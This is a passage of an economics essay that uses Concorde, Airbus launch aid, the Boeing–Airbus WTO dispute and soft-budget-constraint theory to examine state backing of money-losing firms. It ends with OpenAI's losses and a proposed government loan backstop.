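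The Cabinet did a similar sum in January 1968. Cancelling would save about £200 million of future spending, but Britain would owe its own manufacturers about £50 million and might owe France as much as £200 million. If p is the probability of paying France in full, the expected saving in millions of pounds is

200 − 50 − 200p

which is positive only when p is below 75%. The Attorney General could find no legal ground for leaving, so ministers carried on.

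They may have overestimated p. Jenkins later heard strong hints from high-level sources that France would have given way in January 1965 if Britain had held out. M. J. Michell, who worked in the British government's Concorde division from 1969, understood from conversations many years later that French government lawyers had expected to lose in court. Jenkins also thought Labour's clumsy announcement had saved the aircraft. France had serious doubts at the time, and he believed a confidential approach could have ended the project quietly.

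The legal argument for continuing had weakened by 1974. Britain and France had agreed in 1968 on what would count as a fundamental change of circumstances that could release them from the treaty. Early in 1974 officials from both countries concluded that such a change had happened, because the market for Concorde had virtually disappeared. Prime Minister Harold Wilson and President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing met in Paris in July. Ken Binning, then the project's director-general in London, remembered that they spoke of honour and took 15 minutes to agree to complete 16 aircraft.

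The British and French governments also faced pressure at home to keep Concorde. Henri Perrier, a French flight-test engineer, believed that more than 90% of the French public opposed cancellation. Tony Benn, the British minister responsible for Concorde, was also an MP in Bristol, where British workers assembled the aircraft. At a mass meeting of at least 10,000 aircraft workers, someone handed him a note reminding him that his job depended on them.

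### Why Congress could stop the Boeing 2707

Boeing's first design had movable wings and was meant to carry more than 300 passengers at 2.7 times the speed of sound, but it grew too heavy. General Maxwell, who ran the programme for the government, joked that the plane could cross the Atlantic empty or go halfway with a full load. Boeing changed to a fixed wing in 1969, while protests spread against sonic booms and rising costs. President Nixon still supported the project, but Congress ended its funding in March 1971.

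Congress could do this because it votes on federal spending independently of the president, who needed its approval each year. A British government normally commands a majority in the House of Commons, and years of hostile questions and committee reports had little effect on Concorde. The United States also had no foreign partner to compensate, and Kennedy had presented the programme as a series of stages, each of which had to justify the next. In 1973 the Commons Public Accounts Committee criticised Britain and France for committing to finish Concorde in a single stage, without points at which they could withdraw.

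American taxpayers had by then spent more than $1 billion, or about £420 million at the 1971 exchange rate, according to *They Meant Well*, a book on failed British government projects. The United States stopped after spending about ten times as much as Britain had spent on Concorde when British ministers decided to continue in the summer of 1966, which was only about £40 million.

### What Concorde cost and who paid

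By June 1973 the estimate for developing Concorde had risen from about £160 million to £1,065 million. Much of the increase was inflation. *They Meant Well* puts the real increase at just over 200%, compared with nearly 600% in cash terms, and attributes about two-thirds of the real increase to extra development work and a third to corrected estimates. The aircraft's weight caused some of the extra work. A heavier Concorde needed bigger wheels, which no longer fitted inside the wing, so engineers added a bulge to cover them. The bulge increased drag, so the aircraft needed more fuel and a stronger structure to carry that fuel, which added more weight.

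British taxpayers eventually paid about £880 million for Concorde, out of a total of more than £1,700 million. Sixteen airlines had reserved 74 delivery positions by 1967, but the reservations cost little, and the chairman of the British Aircraft Corporation (BAC) called them "phoney orders". Pan American and TWA gave theirs up in January 1973. Only the state-owned British Airways and Air France bought Concordes. They bought nine between them, and the two governments later gave them the five left unsold.

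Even those purchases cost the airlines less than they seemed to. British Airways had paid for its five Concordes with £160 million of public capital, which the government wrote off in 1979 in exchange for 80% of any future Concorde profits. No such profits appeared, and in 1984 the airline ended the arrangement by paying £16.5 million for the spare parts and taking over the cost of supporting the aircraft. It then ran Concorde at an operating profit, but neither government recovered the development cost.

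The economist P. D. Henderson considered the net value of Concorde's side effects "hardly worth bothering about" beside its direct losses. His *Two British Errors* (1977) examined Concorde and Britain's gas-cooled nuclear reactors as two of the country's largest mistakes in public spending. For Concorde, it put rough money values on five side effects: prestige, technical spin-offs, engine noise, the nuisance of supersonic overflight, and the balance of payments. As *They Meant Well* summarises his results, the benefits from prestige and spin-offs nearly cancelled out the nuisance from noise and overflight, at between £10 million and £17 million in 1975 prices. The balance of payments effect came to minus £28 million.

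His estimate of the value of prestige is the most open to doubt, because prestige has no market price. Ministers acted as though it was worth far more, but they may have been valuing the credit they would personally receive, which is worth less to the country than to them.

### Sunk costs, bad forecasts and ownership

Biologists named the Concorde fallacy after the project's well-known persistence. Economists call it the sunk-cost effect, people's tendency to continue with something because they have already spent money on it that they cannot recover. Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer tested it in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985). They asked people to imagine running an aircraft company that had spent $10 million on a plane invisible to radar. The project was 90% complete when a competitor brought out a better plane. Of 48 people, 41 chose to spend the remaining money on finishing theirs.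 When the question didn't mention any earlier spending, only 10 of 60 chose to put money into the plane.

The sunk-cost effect is real, but it explains the early decisions on Concorde poorly. By mid-1966 Britain had spent £40 million, only 16% of the £250 million it then expected to pay for development. The damages that worried ministers were a future cost, so even a government that ignored its past spending would have had to count them. Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) found that business students gave a failing division more money when they had chosen to invest in it themselves. This suggests that a new government with no earlier choice to defend would be quicker to quit, and Labour did try to leave the project within days of taking office.

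By 1974 the two governments had spent much more, but their decision to complete 16 aircraft still may not have been a sunk-cost mistake. *They Meant Well* argues that stopping short of 16 would have made no sense by then. The sunk-cost effect would also have encouraged the governments to build more aircraft in the hope of recovering their losses, but they resisted doing so.

Overoptimistic forecasts did much to keep Concorde going. Michell remembered a constant feeling that all would be well if the project could get past the next problem. In 1967 Peter Champion, an analyst at BAC, predicted Concorde's weight and timetable from the record of earlier aircraft. He came within about 1% on the weight and two years on the date of the certificate of airworthiness. His managing director told him to tear the paper up, but later accepted the analysis. Ministers who received more hopeful figures underestimated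 the cost of continuing when they compared it with the cost of withdrawing.

Britain signed the Concorde treaty for prestige and to please France. Ministers who doubted the project stayed in it between 1964 and 1968 because of the treaty. Jobs mattered more later. In 1962 officials had told the Cabinet that the aircraft industry could survive without Concorde, at least in the short term, but by 1974 thousands of people were building it.

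Ownership of the manufacturer seems to have mattered less. The French state owned Sud Aviation and the British state did not own BAC, yet both governments wavered over Concorde. *They Meant Well* counts at least four occasions on which Britain wanted to abandon it and at least three on which France was inclined to. Ownership might explain why France was somewhat more committed, but France also had a stronger tradition of subsidising industry and hoped to acquire British technology.

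The comparison is also weak because BAC's private shareholders had little to lose. Until 1968 the government paid the company's costs plus a profit, and a Commons committee concluded in 1973 that the manufacturers had borne no risk under the contracts. BAC therefore had as little reason to stop as a state-owned company that expects the state to cover its losses, a condition known as a soft budget constraint. Henry Brooke, a Treasury minister, had complained in 1962 that neither the manufacturers nor the national airline would put their own money into the project.

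State ownership of the airlines had a clearer effect. In May 1962 Sir Henry Hardman, a senior official at the aviation ministry, warned that the government could not easily promote British aircraft while telling its airlines to behave commercially. BOAC, the state airline that later became part of British Airways, doubted that Concorde would be profitable. The government wanted BOAC to order Concorde early to encourage other airlines, and agreed to cover BOAC's commitments if it later rejected the aircraft. No government could have given Pan American the same instructions. Without state-owned airlines, Concorde would probably have had no buyers.

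### The noise dispute in New York

Concorde needed to fly to New York, and its engines were loud. Its designers had aimed to make it no noisier than the Boeing 707 and the Douglas DC-8, the long-range jets of the early 1960s, and they succeeded. But by the time it entered service in 1976, newer jets were much quieter and noise rules were stricter.

In February 1976 the American transportation secretary, William Coleman, approved Concorde flights to Washington and New York for a trial of up to 16 months. The following month the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which ran Kennedy Airport, banned the aircraft. The two airlines said that Concorde could meet the airport's limit of 112 perceived noise decibels, a measure that adjusts loudness for how annoying people find a sound. The Port Authority knew this but wanted more time to assess Concorde's low-frequency noise and the public's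 reaction, which worried it.

The airlines sued, and the British and French governments joined the campaign along with two airframe makers and two engine makers. In May 1977 Judge Milton Pollack ruled that Coleman's decision overrode the local ban. An appeal court disagreed, holding that an airport could still set a reasonable and non-discriminatory noise rule. Pollack then found that the Port Authority's long delay was unreasonable and discriminatory. The appeal court upheld this ruling, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and flights began on 22 November 1977. In June 1978 Coleman's successor, Brock Adams, exempted Concorde from the noise rules for subsonic aircraft.

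The British and French governments thus helped to win an exception from foreign safety and environmental rules for an aircraft they had paid for. Both had state-owned companies to protect. France owned its manufacturer and airline, while Britain owned British Airways and Rolls-Royce, which made the engines. Britain had already started its campaign when it nationalised BAC, its airframe maker, in April 1977, so owning BAC cannot have been the reason it started.

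American regulators had earlier given a similar exemption to the first generation of subsonic jets. Most of those came from Boeing and Douglas, both private companies, which suggests that a manufacturer did not need to be state-owned for its aircraft to be exempted. The US government also supported the airlines in the New York case, although the beneficiaries were foreign. Its own supersonic airliner program had ended by then, so it had no competing aircraft to protect.

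### Safety and the Tu-144

Owen reports that some of those involved in Concorde thought the wish to stay ahead of the Americans had led to hasty decisions. The haste appears more in the early cost and weight estimates than in the testing. Concorde flew about 5,500 hours of tests, compared with fewer than 1,500 for the Boeing 747, and engineers repeatedly heated, cooled and stressed a complete airframe on the ground. Its makers had hoped for a certificate of airworthiness by the end of 1969, but they received it in late 1975, and Concorde carried no passengers before then.

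An Air France Concorde crashed near Paris in July 2000 after a tyre burst on take-off, killing 113 people. Burst tyres had damaged Concorde fuel tanks five times before, without causing a fire. Owners and regulators had tolerated a known weakness, but the crash came decades after the race had ended. British Airways resumed flights the day after the crash, and the British and French authorities suspended Concorde's airworthiness certificates three weeks later.

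The Tu-144 better supports the view that racing leads to deaths. It flew and broke the sound barrier before Concorde did, but the production version needed extensive redesign. On 3 June 1973 a production aircraft broke up during a display at the Paris Air Show, killing all six people on board and eight on the ground.

The official inquiry into the Tu-144 crash found no sign of a technical fault and did not determine the cause, which remains unknown. One explanation is that a French Mirage fighter, which had been photographing the Tu-144 in flight, startled the pilot into a violent manoeuvre. Another is that the crew overstressed the aircraft while trying to outdo Concorde's earlier display. A third is that changes made to the flight controls before the show caused the crash. If the second explanation is right, rivalry contributed to the crash by influencing how the crew flew, and a slower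 development schedule might not have prevented it.

The Tu-144's short commercial life is better evidence of haste. Passenger flights between Moscow and Alma-Ata began on 1 November 1977, six days before the sixtieth anniversary of the October Revolution. They ran about once a week and had frequent technical failures. In May 1978 a newer version caught fire on a test flight and crash-landed, killing two crew members. Passenger service ended the next week, after 55 flights. A programme under less pressure to show a result would probably have kept the aircraft in testing longer. But the pressure to start service by that date may have come as much from the anniversary as from Concorde, which had been carrying passengers for almost two years.

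It is hard to tell how much of the blame belongs to state ownership and how much to the rest of the Soviet system. The same government designed, built, certified and operated the Tu-144, and no independent press or court could challenge it. France also owned a manufacturer and an airline and wanted to win the same race, but Concorde had to satisfy airworthiness authorities in two countries, and later a third, before airlines could use it as they wished.

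## Airbus, a state-backed champion that succeeded

European governments began planning Airbus, now the world's largest maker of airliners, while Concorde was still in development. In 2025 Airbus delivered 793 commercial aircraft and had revenue of €73.4 billion (Airbus, 2026). Concorde's makers built 20 aircraft in all. Taxpayers financed the start of both projects, and two governments took part in both, so comparing them helps to show when state backing produces a lasting business.

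### From partnership to listed company

France and West Germany agreed in May 1969 to develop the A300, a jet with two engines and two aisles for short and medium routes. Britain had pulled out that spring, partly because it doubted that the aircraft would sell. In December 1970 Aérospatiale and Deutsche Airbus set up Airbus Industrie to run the programme, and each took half. Aérospatiale was the French state company that had absorbed Concorde's builder, Sud Aviation, and Deutsche Airbus belonged to German manufacturers. CASA of Spain joined a year later with about 4%. Hawker Siddeley, a private British firm, stayed on to supply the wings and put some of its own money into them. Britain returned in 1979, when British Aerospace, by then a state company, took 20%.

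Airbus Industrie was a partnership under French law. It sold the aircraft, but the partners owned the factories and shared the profits and losses. The national governments negotiated who would build what, according to the Université populaire de Toulouse, a local adult-education association. France got the cockpit and the centre section, Germany the fuselage, Britain the wings and Spain the tail.

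In July 2000 the French, German and Spanish partners merged to form EADS and listed its shares in Paris, Frankfurt and Spain, according to Airbus' *General information* (2026). EADS bought the remaining 20% of Airbus from British Aerospace's successor, BAE Systems, in 2006 and later took the Airbus name. In June 2026 the French state held 10.83% of the shares, the German state 10.82% and the Spanish state 4.08%, just over a quarter in total, according to Zonebourse's *Actionnariat Airbus SE Deutsche Boerse AG* (2026).

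### How launch aid works

Most of the public money reached Airbus as launch aid, which is a government loan for developing a particular aircraft. Each government lends to the manufacturer in its own country years before the first delivery. The manufacturer repays it through a levy on every aircraft it sells. If the aircraft sells better than expected, the levy can continue as a royalty and the government makes a profit. If it sells badly, the repayments fall short and taxpayers bear the loss.

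Suppose a government lends €1 billion and spreads the repayments evenly over 500 deliveries. If the manufacturer sells only 200 aircraft, the government gets back 40% of what it expected. A bank would charge a high interest rate for taking that risk. Over ten years, a debt of €1 billion grows to about €1.5 billion at 4% interest and to about €2.4 billion at 9%. A government that charges 4% when a bank would charge 9% therefore saves a successful manufacturer about €0.9 billion, and covers most of the loss if the aircraft fails.

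Launch aid paid for most of the development of the first Airbus models. In 1992 the United States and the European Community agreed to limit such loans to a third of a new aircraft's development cost and to require repayment within 17 years. The agreement also capped indirect support, such as the American military and space research that helped Boeing.

Germany also protected its manufacturer against currency losses. Airlines pay for aircraft in dollars, but Airbus had many of its costs in European currencies, so a falling dollar could wipe out its profit on a sale. The economist Gernot Klepper gives exchange-rate guarantees and government-supported entry into the market as reasons to study Airbus as a case of strategic trade policy, the use of subsidies to win profit from foreign firms.

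Sales of the A380, a double-deck airliner that entered service in 2007, were disappointing, and Airbus stopped making it in 2021 after 251 deliveries. The lenders' remaining repayments depended on further sales, which ended with production.

Governments gave launch aid to firms they did not own. Britain sold its last ordinary shares in British Aerospace in 1985 and lent the company £450 million for the A330 and A340 two years later. In 2009 Britain offered £340 million for the A350, although by then neither the British state nor any British manufacturer held a stake in Airbus. In the 1970s and for most of the 1980s, the German federal government lent to firms that belonged mainly to private shareholders and regional governments. These loans are good evidence that state ownership did not have a large effect on government support, because state-owned and private partners in the same project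 received the same kind of aid. All four governments had a reason to lend because of the jobs and technology involved.

### Why Airbus found customers

The A300 nearly failed too. Airbus went more than a year in 1976 and 1977 without a new order. It then lent four aircraft to Eastern Air Lines, a private American airline, for a six-month trial. Eastern found them cheap to run and ordered 23 in 1978, whereas no American airline ever bought a Concorde.

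Airbus designed the A300 around what airlines wanted, whereas Concorde's sponsors had chosen a speed first and then looked for airlines that could afford it. When airlines found the A300 too big, its engineers cut it from 300 seats to about 250. That let them use an existing type of American engine instead of waiting for Rolls-Royce to develop a larger one. The change upset the British government, which had hoped to sell the engines, but it made the aircraft cheaper and less risky.

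Airbus also kept making new models. The A310 reused much of the A300, and the A320, which entered service in 1988, began a family of single-aisle jets with more than 12,000 deliveries. Later models shared much of the A320's cockpit design, so pilots could move between them with little retraining, which gave airlines a reason to buy more Airbus jets. One weak product did not ruin the company, but if governments had judged the venture by its first few years of sales, they would have had good reason to end it, as they did with Concorde.

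Governments were slow to loosen their control of EADS. Until 2007 the company had two chief executives, one French and one German. The A380 came to market about two years late, partly because engineers in Hamburg and Toulouse had used incompatible versions of the same design software. In October 2012 the German government blocked a merger between EADS and BAE Systems. Two months later France, Germany and Spain agreed to give up their rights to choose directors and veto management decisions, though they kept some protections for defence work.

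The reform also reduced the votes under joint control. A voting agreement had covered 45.09% of the votes in December 2012, according to AFM's *Sociedad Estatal de Participaciones Industriales* (2026), an entry in the Dutch financial regulator's register. In April 2013 the French state reported 243.6 million votes under the new arrangement, according to AFM's *The French Government*. That was about 29% of the shares then in issue.

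These reforms may have helped Airbus run itself better afterwards, but they cannot explain its rise, because it first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003, when governments still had a strong say in its management. Until then, Airbus had probably faced more pressure to perform from airlines, which were free to buy elsewhere, than from its shareholders.

Foreign safety regulators constrained Airbus as well. The American aviation authority certified the A300 in May 1974, about two months after the French and German authorities did. Airbus needed the American certificate to sell in what was then the world's largest market, and no European government could waive that requirement. Its sponsors accepted outside safety checks because sales depended on them, so their compliance is little evidence of how they would have behaved if the checks had reduced orders. AI developers need no comparable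 certificate to sell a model in most countries.

### Prices, rivals and welfare

Aircraft manufacturing closely resembles the industry in Spencer and Brander's model of research subsidies, because development costs so much that only a few firms can survive. Each aircraft is also cheaper to build than the one before, because workers learn. A new competitor lowers prices but also splits production among more firms, so each firm's costs fall more slowly. Economists therefore could not assume that Airbus had benefited the world, or even Europe.

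In *Industrial Policy and International Competition in Wide-Bodied Jet Aircraft*, Baldwin and Krugman (1988) simulated the A300's entry into the market for medium- to long-range jets. They chose values for costs and demand that reproduced actual sales, then calculated what would have happened without the A300. They found that airlines and passengers gained from lower prices, while Boeing lost profit. It was doubtful whether Europe gained overall, because its taxpayers had paid for the entry.

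In *European Industrial Policy* (1995), Damien Neven and Paul Seabright added the American company McDonnell Douglas to the comparison, making three manufacturers. They also accounted for the savings a firm gets from making several related models. Airbus looked better in their simulations, with a likely positive return on the investment, but much of that return came out of its American competitors' profits. Both studies depend heavily on assumptions about costs that manufacturers keep secret, and the results can change from good to poor when a subsidy is judged over fifteen years instead of thirty.

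*Airbus versus Boeing Revisited*, a 2004 study by Irwin and Pavcnik, estimated how airlines choose between wide-bodied aircraft and then compared prices before and after the 1992 limits on subsidies. Prices rose by about 3.7%, or $3.7 million on a $100 million jet, which fits a 5% rise in the manufacturers' marginal cost (the cost of building one more aircraft). The result suggests that part of the earlier subsidy had gone to airlines as lower prices, including American airlines that paid no European tax. But anything else that raised prices after 1992 would also appear in the estimate.

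Irwin and Pavcnik also simulated the A380's entry into the market and predicted that it would take up to 14.8 percentage points of the long-range wide-body market from the Boeing 747, and even more from Airbus's own large aircraft. A champion's new product can therefore take more market share from its existing products than from its rival's. A government that judges success by the rival's losses may overlook this.

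Lower prices today could mean less innovation later. ITIF (2018), an American technology-policy think tank, argued that Boeing spent almost eight years and more than $15 billion on the 787 before it sold one, and needs large sales to recover that money. If subsidised competitors take those sales, Boeing has less to invest in its next aircraft. The argument is sound but incomplete, because a manufacturer without a strong rival also has less reason to invest. Boeing launched the 787 in 2004, the year after Airbus overtook it in deliveries.

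Airbus's rise was one of several causes of the decline of its weaker American competitors. Lockheed stopped making airliners in the early 1980s, and McDonnell Douglas merged with Boeing in 1997. State backing kept Airbus in the market as a second large manufacturer, but it may also have helped to remove a third.

### Two cases at the World Trade Organization

The United States withdrew from the 1992 agreement in October 2004 and complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about European aid to Airbus. The European Union filed its own complaint about American aid to Boeing the same day. WTO judges found that some of the aid on each side broke trade rules.

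| | European aid to Airbus | American aid to Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| Main subsidies found | Launch aid on better terms than the market offered | Research funding from NASA and the Defense Department, and federal and state tax breaks |
| Harm found | Lost sales for Boeing | Lost sales for Airbus |
| Yearly trade open to retaliation | About $7.5 billion (2019) | About $4 billion (2020) |
| Change made in 2020 | France and Spain raised the interest on their A350 loans | Washington State ended a reduced tax rate for aircraft makers |

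The larger American award measures the harm that remained after both sides had had years to comply. By then the WTO had narrowed its findings against the United States to the tax break in Washington State, where Boeing builds most of its airliners, so the award does not show that Europe gave about twice as much aid as the United States.

Most of the firms that paid for the dispute had nothing to do with aircraft. The WTO authorised the European tariffs on 26 October 2020, according to EU Reporter's *Boeing WTO case*, and they took effect the next month. VATupdate lists 25% European duties on American sweet potatoes, tractors and casino tables, and 25% American duties on French wine and German kitchen knives.

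Under WTO rules, both cases depended on whether a government had given a firm money on better terms than the firm could have got elsewhere, not on who owned it. Boeing was privately owned and received no launch aid, but the judges still found that it had received unlawful subsidies through research contracts and tax breaks. Both governments defended their champions for 17 years.

### The truce and the loan of 2026

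In March 2021 the two sides suspended their tariffs for four months, FlightGlobal reported. In June they extended the suspension to five years, starting on 4 July for British goods and 11 July for EU goods, according to *Suspension of Action* (2021), a notice from the US Trade Representative (USTR). They also said they intended any financing for large airliners to be on market terms, USTR announced.

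The United States and the European Union agreed to the truce partly so that Boeing and Airbus could compete better with China. Biden (2021) said the two sides would work together to "challenge and counter China's non-market practices", which he said gave Chinese companies an unfair advantage. China's state-owned manufacturer Comac was then developing an airliner to compete with the A320 and the Boeing 737.

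A month before the suspension was due to end in July 2026, neither side had announced an extension, Euronews (2026) reported. On 6 July the EU suspended its tariffs again, this time with no end date. It did so because the United States had not reimposed its own tariffs and the dispute had not changed substantially, according to the European Commission's *Reglamento de Ejecución (UE) 2026/1549 de la Comisión* (2026). Britain said in its *Notice on the cooperative framework for Large Civil Aircraft* (2026) that its separate arrangement would continue. Washington made no formal announcement, but The Business Times' *Boeing asks US to intervene over record EU loan to Airbus* cited people familiar with the matter as saying that both sides had set the case aside for now.

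By then a new dispute had begun. On 29 June the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm, announced a €3 billion loan to Airbus for civil and military research, the bank's largest ever (Shelton, 2026, *EIB announces largest-ever loan*). Airbus spent about as much on research and development in 2025, €3.153 billion according to AirInsight. Boeing wrote to the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, noting that the EU had decided to extend the truce only four days earlier and asking him to obtain the full terms.

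Airbus's finance chief, Thomas Toepfer, told reporters that the loan was "completely at market level". In the announcement, he had praised its "highly competitive terms". Both descriptions could be accurate, since a profitable company can borrow cheaply from any lender, but outsiders cannot check without knowing the interest rate. The Business Times noted that the WTO had classed earlier loans from the same bank as subsidies but had dismissed American claims about their role.

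On 26 October Greer said that his office still had no details and that the loan risked violating the truce, which covers tariffs on about $11.5 billion of goods (Rogelberg, *The U.S. and EU could break their tariff truce*, 2026). The EU replied that it was still "fully committed" to the 2021 deal (Naharnet, *US official warns EU Airbus loan puts trade deal at risk*, 2026). The Commission later added that Airbus must pay interest and repay the whole sum (iG, *O que está por trás do acirramento da disputa*, 2026). If so, the bank, unlike a launch-aid lender, does not share the risk of poor sales. Inu Manak of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank in Washington, said that the United States was only voicing its displeasure for now and wanted to talk before going further (interview with the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, carried by iG, 2026).

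## How state backing lets a firm keep losing money

Airbus can repay its loans because it makes a profit, but a frontier developer that spends twice what it earns needs someone to cover the difference every year. The Hungarian economist János Kornai coined the term "soft budget constraint" for the position of firms that can count on such help, as Concorde's British manufacturer could. In the socialist economies of the 1970s, state firms did not fear bankruptcy, and profit hardly affected their decisions. A firm with a hard budget constraint has only its earnings and what investors choose to give it, and it closes if that is too little.

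Kornai described four ways to soften a firm's budget constraint: subsidies, negotiated tax relief, easy credit, and official prices high enough to cover the firm's costs. None of them requires the state to own shares, and *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) applies the idea to market economies as well as socialist ones. What matters most is whether the firm expects a rescue, because a rescue that nobody foresaw cannot have made it careless beforehand. Such a rescue may still make other firms careless later.

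### Why a funder keeps paying

Most early explanations of soft budgets relied on political motives, such as a government's wish to avoid unemployment. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) showed that a funder who cares only about profit can also end up continuing to fund a firm that loses money.

Suppose a project costs $1 billion. A good project finishes in a year and returns $2 billion. A slow one returns nothing in the first year, needs another $1 billion, and then returns $1.5 billion. The managers know which kind they have, but the funder finds out only after spending the first billion.

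| What the funder does with a slow project | Funder's result |
|---|---|
| Never starts it | $0 |
| Starts it, then stops after a year | −$1 billion |
| Starts it, then pays to finish | −$0.5 billion |

The funder would prefer never to have started, but once it has spent the first $1 billion, it gains by paying another $1 billion to receive $1.5 billion, so it pays. It ignores past spending and considers only what the next billion will bring, so this is different from the sunk-cost effect that people often blame for Concorde.

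In the model, managers gain from a finished project and lose from one that the funder stops halfway. Those with slow projects would never ask for money if they believed the funder would stop them, but they foresee that it won't, so they ask. The funder may accept this, because each good project earns $1 billion and each slow one loses $500 million. Funding all of them breaks even when one in three is good.

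### What makes the constraint hard

In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, splitting funding among several lenders makes the threat to stop funding slow projects believable. The first bank has only $1 billion, so a slow project needs a second bank to finish it. The second bank cannot see how carefully the first has supervised the project, and it wants a share of the return. That leaves the first bank with less of the reward for good supervision, so it supervises less and the project's expected return falls. If the return falls from $1.5 billion to $0.9 billion, finishing the project would lose money, and the banks stop funding it. Managers with slow projects therefore don't seek funding in the first place.

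A central government has the opposite problem, because it can always find the second billion. Dewatripont and Maskin note that it can even print the money. It is also more likely to keep funding a losing project if it tries to serve the public instead of making a profit. Suppose that finishing a project would cost $1 billion and return $0.8 billion, but would be worth $0.3 billion to the people working on it. A bank would stop, but a government that counted the workers' gain would continue, because the total benefit would be $1.1 billion.

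The model's central funder is a lender that owns no shares in the project. It refinances the project because it has plenty of money and cannot commit to refusing. Maskin (1996) observed that the West's decentralised economies seemed much less prone to soft budgets than Eastern Europe's but were not immune.

Rules can also limit a government's support for a failing company. The European Union generally lets a member state give such a company rescue or restructuring aid only once in ten years. Italy lent the airline Alitalia €900 million in 2017, when private investors owned most of it. The European Commission later ruled the loans illegal, and Alitalia stopped flying in October 2021. But a new state-owned airline, ITA Airways, took over much of its business with €1.35 billion of public capital approved by the Commission. Alitalia closed because of the rule, but the state kept supporting a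 national airline. Senator Sanders's proposed ban on using his AI fund for bailouts would be even weaker, since Congress could repeal it or find the money elsewhere.

A hard budget constraint can also stop projects that are worth finishing. Dewatripont and Maskin add a third kind of project, which is slow but very profitable. If a project costs $2 billion over two years and returns $3 billion, it is worth finishing, yet small lenders may refuse to fund it to the end. Supporters of AI developers think they are funding projects of this kind. Several years of losses cannot prove them wrong, because until the results arrive, a patient investor behaves the same way as one who keeps funding a failing project.

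### How tolerance of losses changes competition

A firm that can survive losses can charge less than its rivals. The economists David Sappington and Gregory Sidak argued in 2003 that state-owned enterprises have more reason than private firms to do this, because their managers and political masters often value size as well as profit. One simple way to write such a goal is

(1 − w) × profit + w × revenue = revenue − (1 − w) × cost

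where w is the weight on revenue. The right-hand side shows that the firm behaves as if it paid only a fraction of its costs.

Suppose two firms sell the same service, each unit costs $60 to supply, and the price starts at $100 and falls by $1 for every unit either firm sells. If both firms want only profit, the price settles at about $73 and both make money. If one of them instead puts a 75% weight on revenue and 25% on profit, it behaves as if a unit cost $15. It expands until the price falls to $57.50, at which point its rival stops selling and it loses $2.50 on every unit.

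Sappington and Sidak also noted that a state-owned enterprise may choose a technology with high fixed costs and low unit costs, partly because this makes it easier to comply with a rule against selling below unit cost. AI already has this cost structure, since training a model is expensive and answering one more question is cheap. A lab could therefore obey such a rule and still lose billions.

Models of mixed oligopoly, in which a public firm competes with a few private ones, give a similar result under a more charitable assumption about the public firm's aims. In a 1989 paper by Giovanni De Fraja and Flavio Delbono, the public firm tries to maximise the welfare of the whole country, including its customers, so it produces more than a private firm would. The table below shows an example in which the price is again $100 minus total sales, and each unit a firm makes costs it $1 more than the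 one before.

| Firm A | Firm B | A's output | B's output | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Private | 25 | 25 | $50 |
| Public | Private, domestic | 40 | 20 | $40 |
| Public | Private, foreign | 50 | 17 | $33 |

Kenneth Fjell and Debashis Pal found in 1996 that when its rival is foreign, the public firm ignores the rival's lost profit and expands further. Its last unit costs $50 to make and sells for $33. A well-meaning government might choose this low price because customers at home gain from it. That reasoning doesn't extend to exports, where the savings go to foreigners. A government that sold AI cheaply abroad would need some other motive, such as driving out a foreign competitor.

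These models suit a government that controls the firm. A state with a 5% stake in OpenAI cannot set its prices, and the other shareholders would object to losing money for the public's benefit. Private firms also give up profit to grow when investors allow it. Uber had operating losses of about $30 billion before its first full year of operating profit in 2023. OpenAI has cut the prices of its latest models to win customers, as Jin reported in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*.

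### Chinese steel, solar panels and electric cars

Chinese industry has the largest recent examples of state-backed firms that kept producing at a loss. In 2015 the members of the China Iron and Steel Association, which include most of the country's big mills, lost 64.5 billion yuan (about $10 billion). Many were state-owned. Yet Chinese steel output fell only about 2% that year, to 804 million tonnes, and exports rose to 112 million tonnes, more than Japan's entire production. Local governments wanted to keep the jobs and tax revenue, and state banks kept lending. Foreign steelmakers, who had no such support, closed plants.

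State support had limits. Dongbei Special Steel, owned mainly by the province of Liaoning, missed repeated bond payments in 2016 and entered bankruptcy proceedings. A private steelmaker took control the following year.

The solar panel industry followed a similar course, though most of its firms were private. By the end of 2024 the world's factories could make about twice as many panels as customers wanted, according to the International Energy Agency, and most of those factories were in China. Longi and Tongwei, both private companies, lost 8.6 billion yuan and 7 billion yuan that year. Local governments had encouraged the industry with cheap land, tax relief and loans, each hoping to have a successful manufacturer of its own. The resulting oversupply hurt shareholders and foreign competitors but greatly benefited people buying solar panels.

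The electric carmaker NIO is a closer parallel to OpenAI's proposed stake. In 2020 NIO was short of cash, and investors led by the city government of Hefei put in 7 billion yuan for about 24% of its main Chinese business. NIO survived, its share price soared, and the state investors sold back part of their stake at a large profit the next year. But NIO kept losing money. In 2024 it lost 22.4 billion yuan while delivering about 222,000 cars, or roughly 101,000 yuan ($14,000) per car. By then much of its funding had come from the stock market and from CYVN, an investment company controlled by Abu Dhabi's government. Hefei's money kept NIO going through the months when private investors would not fund it, and other investors financed most of the later losses.

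The carmaker WM Motor also had state shareholders. The state-owned carmaker SAIC and a Shanghai state investment fund led a 10 billion yuan funding round for WM Motor in 2020, but it sought court protection from its creditors three years later. Private solar firms, meanwhile, received enough support to build far too many factories, so local rivalry and easy credit explain the excess capacity better than state shareholdings do.

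### OpenAI's losses and the backstop dispute

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 50% more than in the second. Its adjusted operating loss still rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to documents that Jin describes. Costs therefore grew by about $4.1 billion, more than the roughly $3.3 billion increase in revenue. The adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion that OpenAI paid employees in shares, Interfax-Ukraine reported, citing CNBC.

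A frontier developer can avoid losses on this scale. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the same quarter. OpenAI's operating margin improved from −150% to −109%, so it could eventually become profitable if its costs rose more slowly than its sales.

On 5 November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested at a *Wall Street Journal* conference that the government could ["backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen"], as quoted in Tangermann's *Trump Admin Says It's Not Bailing Out the AI Industry*. A backstop is a promise to pay if the borrower cannot. Friar said it would lower the cost of borrowing and let OpenAI borrow more against each dollar of its own money, according to Storyboard18.

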